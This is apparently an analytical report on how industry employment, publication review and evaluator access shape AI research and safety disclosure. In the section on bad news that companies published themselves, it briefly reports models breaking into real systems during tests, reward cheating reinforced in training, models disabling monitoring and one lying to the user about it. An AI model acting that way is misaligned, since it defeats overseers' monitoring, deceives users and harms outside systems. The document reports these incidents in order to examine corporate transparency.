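Suppose researchers who join companies go from publishing four papers a year to two. Part of that fall might have happened anyway, since changing jobs takes time and some years are better for a field than others. So economists also look at people who changed jobs but stayed in universities. If their output fell from four papers to three and a half, changing jobs by itself seems to reduce output by half a paper, and the remaining one and a half are the estimated effect of joining a company. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

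The comparison assumes that the two groups' output would have changed in the same way if nobody had joined a company, even if the groups started at different levels. Nobody can observe that directly, so economists check whether the groups' output followed similar trends before the move. Similar trends make the assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

### Fewer papers and more patents

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The Census data include people who have stopped writing papers, whom a study based on papers alone would lose track of.

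One study compared academics who left for industry between 2004 and 2018, and stayed there for several years, with academics of similar age and field who moved from one university to another. Three years after the move, those who joined industry were writing 65% fewer papers a year and receiving 530% more patents, relative to the comparison group, and their pay had risen by 63%.

The 530% increase in patents looks large because the leavers had so few to begin with. Before the move, they averaged 0.06 patents a year, or about one every 17 years. Afterward, they averaged about 0.38, or roughly two every five years. Their papers fell 65%, from 2.09 a year to about 0.7. On these averages, a leaver gave up more than four papers for each extra patent. The patent figure is also imprecise. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 120% to 1,700%, while the fall in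 papers is between 57% and 71%.

The 63% relative rise in pay only brought researchers who joined companies about level with the comparison group. They had earned over a third less before the move, probably because many of them were students or postdocs. Very large sums go to only a few people. In 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.94 million, compared with $392,000 for the top 1% in academia (both in 2015 dollars). Someone near the top would give up a lot of pay by returning to a university, and so has a larger secondary interest than most researchers in other fields ever have.

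"Industry" in this study means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals and banks. The before-and-after results use about 13,500 yearly observations, which cover far fewer people than the full 42,000. Academics who stay in academia may still have industry ties. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of AI academics had a second job outside academia, up from 9.9% in earlier years, and those figures exclude most consulting.

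### Moves to the largest technology companies

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied a narrower group of employers: Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft. They matched papers from 89 computer science conferences to the online career profiles of about 150,000 researchers. Of those who finished a PhD in 2005, 5% worked at one of the six companies three years later, and 26% had tenure-track university posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship. For the 2020 graduates, the figures were 11% and 15%.

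They then compared people who moved to one of the six companies with people who moved into tenure-track posts. Five years after the move, the company group's annual output was down by about 57% relative to the tenure-track group. The fall was 46% for papers at AI conferences and 65% for papers in the rest of computer science. Before the move, those who joined companies had averaged about half a conference paper a year, so 57% amounts to one paper fewer every three and a half years. (Akcigit and colleagues start from a higher level because their database covers much more than these conferences.)

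Tenure-track researchers are a high bar for comparison because they need papers to keep their jobs. Their output dipped after the move and then started growing again. The 57% therefore measures the difference in output between two career paths. Someone who would otherwise have taken a university job with less pressure to publish might have lost less output by joining Google.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers and 1,978 fewer other computer science papers are published each year because researchers choose top companies over academic posts. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say it could be too high or too low. Researchers who joined companies had been publishing more and more before they moved, especially in AI. The estimate is too high if they were making a special effort to get hired, because their output would then have dropped wherever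 they went. It is too low if their output would have kept growing at a university.

The estimate may also count authorships rather than papers. Its totals are close to the average fall per person multiplied by about 10,700 people. If they were calculated that way, a paper that two departing colleagues would have written together counts as two missing papers, and one that their old collaborators wrote without them still counts as missing.

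### Impact and novelty

The mix of influential work also changes. Miserocchi and colleagues counted a researcher as having high impact in a given year if citations to that year's papers over the following three years were in the top tenth. Relative to the tenure-track group, researchers who moved to companies became more likely to reach this level in AI (up 0.4 percentage points from 0.8%) and less likely to reach it in other areas of computer science (down 0.4 points from 1.5%). The direction is fairly clear, but each change amounts to only about four researchers in a thousand, so it would be misleading to say that high-impact AI work rises by half.

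After researchers joined companies, their chance of producing any cited paper in a given year fell from 26% to about 15%. So most company researchers become less visible to the public, while a few become more prominent.

Outside AI, output fell most in databases, human-computer interaction, security and robotics. Miserocchi and colleagues worry most about the public consequences in areas like security and robotics. Hospitals and factories are starting to use robots, and the people best able to judge whether these behave safely increasingly work for companies. Miserocchi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the overall pattern, though they cannot distinguish between them with the data: companies may keep research private that a university would have published, or may move people to areas where the companies have an advantage, such as language models.

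A third study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to companies, and that their research tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. This can be consistent with the rise in high-impact AI papers, because an average can fall while the number of big successes goes up. Citation counts also partly reflect how many people use a company's software and models.

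Lower novelty is not necessarily a bad sign for safety research. Repeating a known test on each new model is unoriginal and very useful.

### Whom the companies recruit

Part of the change may come from the kind of person who moves. To test how much companies value a publication record, Miserocchi and colleagues used ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes rejected submissions and referees' scores, to compare first-time authors whose papers were accepted with similar authors whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points a year later, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Companies therefore recruit people partly because they publish well, even though they publish much less after they move.

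*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier paper by Jurowetzki and others, similarly found that researchers who moved from academia to industry had the highest publication and citation figures in its sample of about 60,700. But the leavers in the Census data had written fewer papers a year than the academics who changed universities (2.09 against 3.39). The difference probably comes from which employers each dataset covers. Google hires people with strong records, while those who leave for "any employer outside higher education" also include many who couldn't find, or didn't want, a university post.

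Researchers' motives for moving may also explain some of the change in their output. In a survey of 469 scientists in Germany, not specifically in AI, Dreier and co-authors found that an earlier intention to leave academia was the main predictor of who moved to industry. Scientists who received a job offer but had no wish to leave were the least likely to go. Someone who is tired of writing papers may take a company job for that reason, and would perhaps have published less at a university as well. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign that the two groups' output was diverging before the move, which reduces this concern, but researchers can lose interest in publishing at the same time as they change jobs.

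### From AI researchers to safety researchers

Nobody seems to have done the same analysis for safety researchers, and there are good reasons not to apply the 57% or 65% figure to them.

The findings are old for this field. Akcigit and colleagues studied moves up to 2018. Miserocchi and colleagues had data to 2023 but required five years of records after each move, so their latest moves also date from 2018. The researchers in both studies therefore changed jobs before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed. OpenAI is also not among the six companies.

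Safety researchers also publish in places these studies may miss. A researcher who spends a year testing a model for a system card, or who writes for a company's website, may add nothing to a count of conference papers. The fall in papers could therefore overstate how much safety researchers' public output would drop.

On the other hand, none of the data include internal work. A researcher who stops publishing may be building products, managing a team, running safety tests that only colleagues see, or writing papers that the company won't release. These possibilities have very different consequences. Someone who finds a dangerous fault and gets it fixed before release has done valuable safety work even without a paper, although outsiders can't learn from it or check it. Published patents fill little of this gap because they describe inventions, not findings such as evidence that a model deceives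 its users.

Akcigit and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to do long-term work on alignment and safety because companies may neglect it for commercial reasons. They did not test this idea, and publication counts by Strauss and colleagues are evidence against it, since safety made up a larger share of companies' papers than of universities'. Companies may be more willing to publish on safety than on methods that a competitor could copy.

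A fall in the number of papers does not show that the remaining papers are biased. Suppose a company researcher finishes ten studies, five with results the company would welcome and five with results it would not, and the company releases four. The number of papers is the same however the company chooses them. If it chooses without regard to the results, about two of the four will be unwelcome, and readers will see fewer studies but a fair sample. If it holds back unwelcome results, all four will be welcome.

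The fall does show how much room companies could have to choose which papers to release. Oostrom's work on psychiatric drugs suggests that unpublished trials account for a good part of the funding effect in that field. If AI researchers at companies leave even half of their potential papers unpublished, how the company decides which ones to release matters a great deal.

### Publication rules at Google and OpenAI

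Google published AI papers freely until 2023, when it began letting its researchers release them only after the company had had the chance to use the findings in its products. It was worried that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. The Washington Post first reported the change, which FOX Business also covered in *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*.

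In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules further. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main points. DeepMind would hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today. (The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current chatbots.)

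Delays like these protect a commercial lead and need not distort anyone's view of safety. Two other decisions in the same report are more troubling. According to *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, an article on the Egyptian news site El Balad, DeepMind stopped a paper indicating that its Gemini model was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. It also blocked a paper on security weaknesses in ChatGPT because OpenAI might have taken it as a hostile act. In both cases, the company appears to have withheld findings because of their content, which a count of papers cannot show.

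DeepMind disputed part of this in ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, saying that it still publishes hundreds of papers and that when it finds a security weakness, it gives the developer time to fix it before publishing. That is normal practice in computer security and a reasonable explanation for delaying the ChatGPT paper. It does not explain stopping a paper about the safety of Gemini, though that paper may simply have been weak. The evidence for both cases comes from unnamed scientists who spoke to one newspaper, and two papers are too few to show how often this happens.

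OpenAI has cited safety as a reason to publish less. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because extremely powerful AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Miles Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one of his reasons for leaving. Both could be right, since the same approval process can block dangerous instructions and embarrassing results, and one document can contain both. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that what AI companies regard as vital trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

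Researchers who leave a company may still not be free to describe what it chose not to publish. In October 2026 two people who had resigned from DeepMind in Britain over Google's military work drew attention to a contract clause that barred them for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the lifelong part for new employees but did not amend existing contracts. British law overrides such a clause when a worker reveals certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause but thought it would intimidate people anyway.

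## Accounts from inside AI companies

People who have worked at a company sometimes know which papers it stopped or softened. Since 2020, researchers at Google and OpenAI have described several disputes over what they could publish and whom they could talk to. Some wrote under their own names about what had happened to them. Other accounts are anonymous or second-hand, and the companies dispute many of the details.

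### Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led policy research and then advised executives and the board on preparing for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its staff's work from so many angles, that he could not publish on everything that mattered to him. He thought it was reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had "become too much" for him.

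He also wanted to be less biased. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working with its people every day, and was sure that some bias had affected his analysis. He wrote that people were right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflicts of interest. He expected leaving to make him more believable, particularly about the speed of AI progress, because people often dismissed companies' warnings about it as hype.

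Brundage is a good witness because he described his own experience, admitted a weakness in his work, and in the same post praised OpenAI and encouraged most people to work there. He also thanked Sam Altman and Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, for their input on earlier drafts, so OpenAI's leaders had a chance to correct him before he published, though showing them the draft may also have softened what he wrote. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

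However, he did not name any paper that OpenAI had blocked or changed, and he gave several reasons for leaving without saying which mattered most. The constraints he described could have come from slow, cautious review at a famous company rather than dislike of particular findings. He also thought policy research benefited from being done outside a company more often than safety and security research did, so his account may not apply to people who test models.

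OpenAI offered to support Brundage's next project with money, early access to models, and API credits, which let researchers run a company's models without paying. It assured him it would not review his work before publication. He had not yet decided whether to accept, because he thought the support might compromise "the reality and/or perception of independence".

In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, but accepts API credits from six companies, including OpenAI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage said he was most confident that an explicit policy was better than drifting into dependence on the companies being audited.

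Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, toward the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. So an organization can raise a substantial sum without company money. But the donors Brundage listed in *The Launch of AVERI* include current and former employees of AI companies, who may own shares in them. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. No donor provides most of the budget, which limits each one's influence.

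### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI's economic research team was part of Brundage's group until shortly before he left, when it moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. A year later, people close to the team made a more specific complaint about which kinds of results OpenAI was willing to publish.

WIRED, citing four anonymous sources, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. The sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025 after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits,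 Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of the WIRED story.

Later retellings made the charge harsher. WIRED reported that Cunningham described a tension between two roles in his message, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* said he had written that the team was "pretty much" functioning as an advocacy arm. WIRED learned of the message from its sources, and Cunningham declined to comment, so the public has only other people's accounts of his views.

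OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, a summary of the WIRED story. The company also said its economists still published rigorous work. This does not directly answer the charge, because a team can study more subjects and still hold back unwelcome results, and Chatterji, the chief economist, had started about a year before Cunningham left.

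Kwon also responded to Cunningham's departure in a memo to staff. According to the summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*, he wrote that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems. That is a sensible aim for a company but less suitable as a rule for publishing research, because economists may find that AI is putting people out of work long before anyone knows what to do about it.

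The team has kept working since then, including on employment, the subject critics most expected it to stay silent about. One of its labour economists gave a public talk in April 2026, *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also brings in university economists, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, part-time to lead their own projects. OpenAI's *The participation economy* uses data from its coding tool, Codex, to describe how AI agents are changing work. It presents the change in hopeful terms, with people moving from producing every part of a task to setting its direction and judging the results.

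The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal* reports that about three dozen OpenAI researchers worked with the company's policy team on proposals for sharing AI's economic benefits. Readers are unlikely to mistake an openly labelled policy paper for neutral research, but the collaboration shows that research and advocacy are closely linked at OpenAI, as Cunningham reportedly complained.

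None of these publications can settle whether OpenAI held back unfavourable results in 2025. That would take the unreleased drafts or on-the-record testimony about them. Cunningham now works at METR, and his staff page there, *Tom Cunningham*, mentions his published research on how people use ChatGPT but not the dispute.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

An older case at Google is better documented, and the paper at its centre is now public. In 2020 Google added a review of "sensitive topics" to its existing checks on research papers. Reuters revealed the review that December, using internal documents and interviews with staff. Researchers had to consult Google's legal, policy and public relations teams before working on topics such as analysing faces and emotions, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. One senior manager told researchers to "strike a positive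 tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, but added that they need not hide from real challenges.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company. It warned about the environmental impact and biases of large language models, which Google used in its search engine. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru asked for an explanation and set out conditions for staying. In December 2020, Google ended her employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her.

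Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave scientific reasons for the decision. He said the paper ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had submitted it for internal review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks before. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared at an academic conference in March 2021 and became one of the best-known works on the subject, so readers can judge Dean's criticisms for themselves. Some may be fair, but a reviewer who thinks a paper has left out relevant work normally asks the authors to add it. Concern about the company's reputation better explains why Google demanded that its employees take their names off the paper, although the demand does not prove that motive.

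The internal documents are the strongest evidence. Whatever the truth about Gebru's departure, they show that Google involved public relations staff in decisions about research and that at least one manager asked scientists to change their tone. The documents do not establish how many papers the review changed.

### OpenAI's agreements not to criticise the company

Whether people speak after leaving depends partly on what they could lose. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it. Those who refused to sign, or who broke the promise, could lose shares they had already earned, which for some were worth millions of dollars. At least one former employee said they lost shares worth several times their family's net worth by refusing to sign, according to *OpenAI تلغي اتفاقية مثيرة للجدل مع الموظفين*, a report in the Egyptian newspaper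 Al-Wafd.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the term. OpenAI removed it from its exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual. It told them it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Kwon apologised for the distress the terms had caused.

Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat gave former employees a strong reason to keep quiet, so their silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied. In June 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a group of insiders complained publicly that OpenAI had used hardball tactics, including these agreements, to stop workers from voicing concerns.

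At least one senior former employee, Brundage, has openly criticised OpenAI since the change. In March 2025 he accused the company of "rewriting history" about the cautious release of its GPT-2 model in 2019, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). His farewell post five months earlier was much milder, perhaps because he was still an employee when he wrote it.

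### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak believe the decision was connected to their contacts with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it fired all three for mishandling sensitive information.

The dispute began with the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine internal records of the incident, and made Korbak their main technical contact. METR also brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. That summer, Greenblatt and Balesni each wrote proposals asking companies not to build models that hide their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Researchers read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

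On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff then asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

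OpenAI said its investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that staff were not supposed to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

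The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. In The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI blamed the way he communicated with METR but gave no details, and adds, "talking to METR was my job". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Balesni as saying the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it.

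Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed access for work, and said she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it thought she had done wrong.

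Several facts support OpenAI's side. A company has good reason to protect the designs of its models, and even Anthropic, which gives METR's staff access close to that of employees, tells its own staff not to share model architectures with them. OpenAI had also tolerated strong public criticism from these researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI also did not use the firings to break with METR, which the three had feared it would do. In November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

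Other facts support the researchers. OpenAI has made serious accusations without publishing evidence, and the three say it hasn't shown them any privately either. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. Some of the messages no longer exist, so neither side can use them to prove its case. Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the firings believed the researchers, but those outsiders had no special access to the evidence.

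The researchers are not certain of OpenAI's motive. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said that part of him hoped the cause was just a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people. On the public evidence, a badly run investigation, deliberate retaliation, and a real breach that OpenAI has chosen not to describe are equally plausible.

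The firings could discourage other researchers from speaking, whichever explanation is correct. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but employees who don't know which conversations are forbidden have reason to be careful. The three asked OpenAI to publish clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, saying that employees otherwise had to guess. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

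In an earlier, similar dispute, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats, Suspecting Leak Of Sensitive Information To Outside Expert*. He also said that human resources staff had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security, as Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*.

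Critics see a pattern of retaliation in these cases. A more innocent explanation is that safety researchers talk to people at other organisations more than most employees do, because their field depends on it. They therefore have more chances to break confidentiality rules and are more likely to come under suspicion after a leak.

### Bad news that companies published themselves

Companies also release findings that make them look bad. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations, but a mistake in the setup had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models were also at fault, because they had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

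The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. Shelving a nearly finished model costs a company far more than publishing an awkward paper, so this is good evidence that internal safety findings can lead a company to change its commercial plans. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the commercial sacrifice was short.

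Such disclosures are most persuasive when outsiders could not have discovered the problem. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, and METR was about to publish its own investigation, so OpenAI could hardly have concealed the attack. But in its report on 26 August, OpenAI also volunteered that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. METR was in no position to reveal this because, as MINT Research notes, its agreed investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

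Anthropic made a similar admission about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It said it had not measured how well its checks on training worked, and that those checks had not caught every faulty training environment in time. Few outsiders could have found that out. OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models had switched off monitoring systems during a task. In one, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about doing so.

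Critics have questioned the timing of OpenAI's disclosures. In a September letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why it had not revealed earlier incidents in which its agents may have used other organisations' websites to coordinate. The letter cited researchers who believed OpenAI had known by June about one of these incidents, which involved a German website.

These disclosures show that companies do not suppress everything unwelcome, but they are less useful for judging what the companies leave out. Admitting some faults can make a company's reassurances more believable, so even a company that cares only about its reputation has a reason to publish some bad news.

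### Why individual cases give no rate

Counting known cases of suppressed research cannot show which company is worse, or whether either has improved, because former employees may be more afraid to speak in some cases than in others. Suppose one company blocks five papers because it dislikes their findings, and three of the authors later leave and say so. Another blocks sixty, but its former employees are more afraid of losing money or work, and only three speak. The public hears three stories about each company, although the second has suppressed twelve times as many papers.

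The people who speak are also unlikely to be typical. Those who leave are often unhappier than those who stay, and find it easier to talk. Someone who has just been fired has a reputation to defend. Current employees may own shares and want to keep their jobs, which gives them reason to avoid criticizing the company. When Mowshowitz wrote about the October firings at OpenAI, he noted that no current employees had commented on them publicly. Their silence would be expected whether they thought the decision fair or were afraid to object.

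*Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* cites an August 2024 Fortune report that more than half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left within a few months. These departures can't replace testimony, because people left for different reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, complained that safety had come second to new products, which is a different charge from suppressing research. Others may have had better offers.

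Cases that reflect well on companies are also a selected sample, because companies decide which of their unwelcome findings to release. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its September assessment was one of five such documents or one of fifty. Estimating how often companies release such findings would require a list of everything researchers submitted for publication review in a given period, with what each paper found and what the company did with it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic presumably have most of that information.

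## Outside evaluators that depend on companies for access or money

Outside evaluators can examine records that AI companies keep private and tell the public what they find. Several well-known evaluators refuse payment from the companies they examine, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models and read internal documents, and they usually want to be invited back.

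METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since 2023, 12 of which METR did in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without any company's involvement, were all of Chinese models that anyone can download. METR could have tested some of the other models as an ordinary customer after their release, but customers can't test a model before its release or see how the company trained it.

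Redwood Research has relied on company access too. In 2024 its researcher Ryan Greenblatt studied one of Anthropic's models with the same access as an employee. He disclosed that Anthropic's communications team had looked over his public comment about the arrangement before he posted it.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Three outsiders examined OpenAI's records of the July attack on Hugging Face: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, whom METR hired as a contractor. In their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they are unusually frank about the conditions they worked under.

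METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It could probably have paid for the credits itself, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, according to its *Updates* page. But it could not have bought the transcripts of what the models did, which only OpenAI had.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover. The scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's response, including its planned fixes. A critic of OpenAI would have wanted to know about all of these to judge whether the company had any warning and whether it reacted well.

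The data were incomplete at first. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report to the company, the researchers raised questions about how it had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts for a third visit in the middle of the month. The researchers learned only then that a term they had thought meant a project phase was the name of one of the AI agents. The mistake was small, but it shows that an evaluator with partial data can make errors without any pressure from the company. METR thanked OpenAI for sharing more, and said the final data still missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

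The researchers had AI agents do much of the reading because there were more than a thousand transcripts, all extremely long. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later comment that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The free credits were for OpenAI's models, so the researchers presumably used the company's own products to help investigate it.

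Before publication, OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The researchers' private report to the company had quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. The company also removed some figures. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

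OpenAI's feedback covered more than secrets, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Many such edits are harmless, and authors might welcome corrections from someone who knows the system. Changes in emphasis and tone are harder for outsiders to judge, because they can alter what readers remember without making any statement false.

In a footnote, the researchers wrote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

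Most readers know about these concerns only because the researchers disclosed them. The motive was not purely selfish, since the public would learn less if companies stopped inviting outside evaluators, but softening a report for that reason weakens it just as much as softening it out of self-interest.

Their assurance that the findings stand is good evidence that they published nothing they believed to be false, but weaker evidence that the effect on the report was small. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiment also knew they were biased, but greatly underestimated how much.

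Publishing the earlier versions would let readers see what changed. METR (2026) did this with its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, releasing both the original and an updated version, with an appendix explaining the differences.

METR does not seem to have lost access because of the Hugging Face report. In October it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI agreed to further assessments. But on 1 October OpenAI fired Korbak, the investigators' main contact there.

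### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 both companies promised outside evaluators more freedom. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Editorial control is the power to approve, change or block a report's contents, which goes further than removing narrowly defined secrets. The same month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that included independent evaluation but no details of how it should work.

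Evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters, the evaluators asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The companies offered less in private negotiations than they promised in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal would have had company employees watch the evaluators work. Another would have stopped an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

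Banning evaluators from working with two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would also make the companies harder to compare. Few organisations have enough expertise to do this work, and METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

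Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but nearly everything about an unreleased model is confidential. If a company defines the term broadly, its right to remove confidential information can work almost like a veto over what evaluators publish.

One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. Reuters had not yet published its story, so publicity alone cannot explain the change, though the company may have known that reporters were asking. All the evidence about the negotiating positions comes from unnamed people, but the companies' replies confirm that some evaluators would need approval to publish.

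### Anthropic's terms of 15 October

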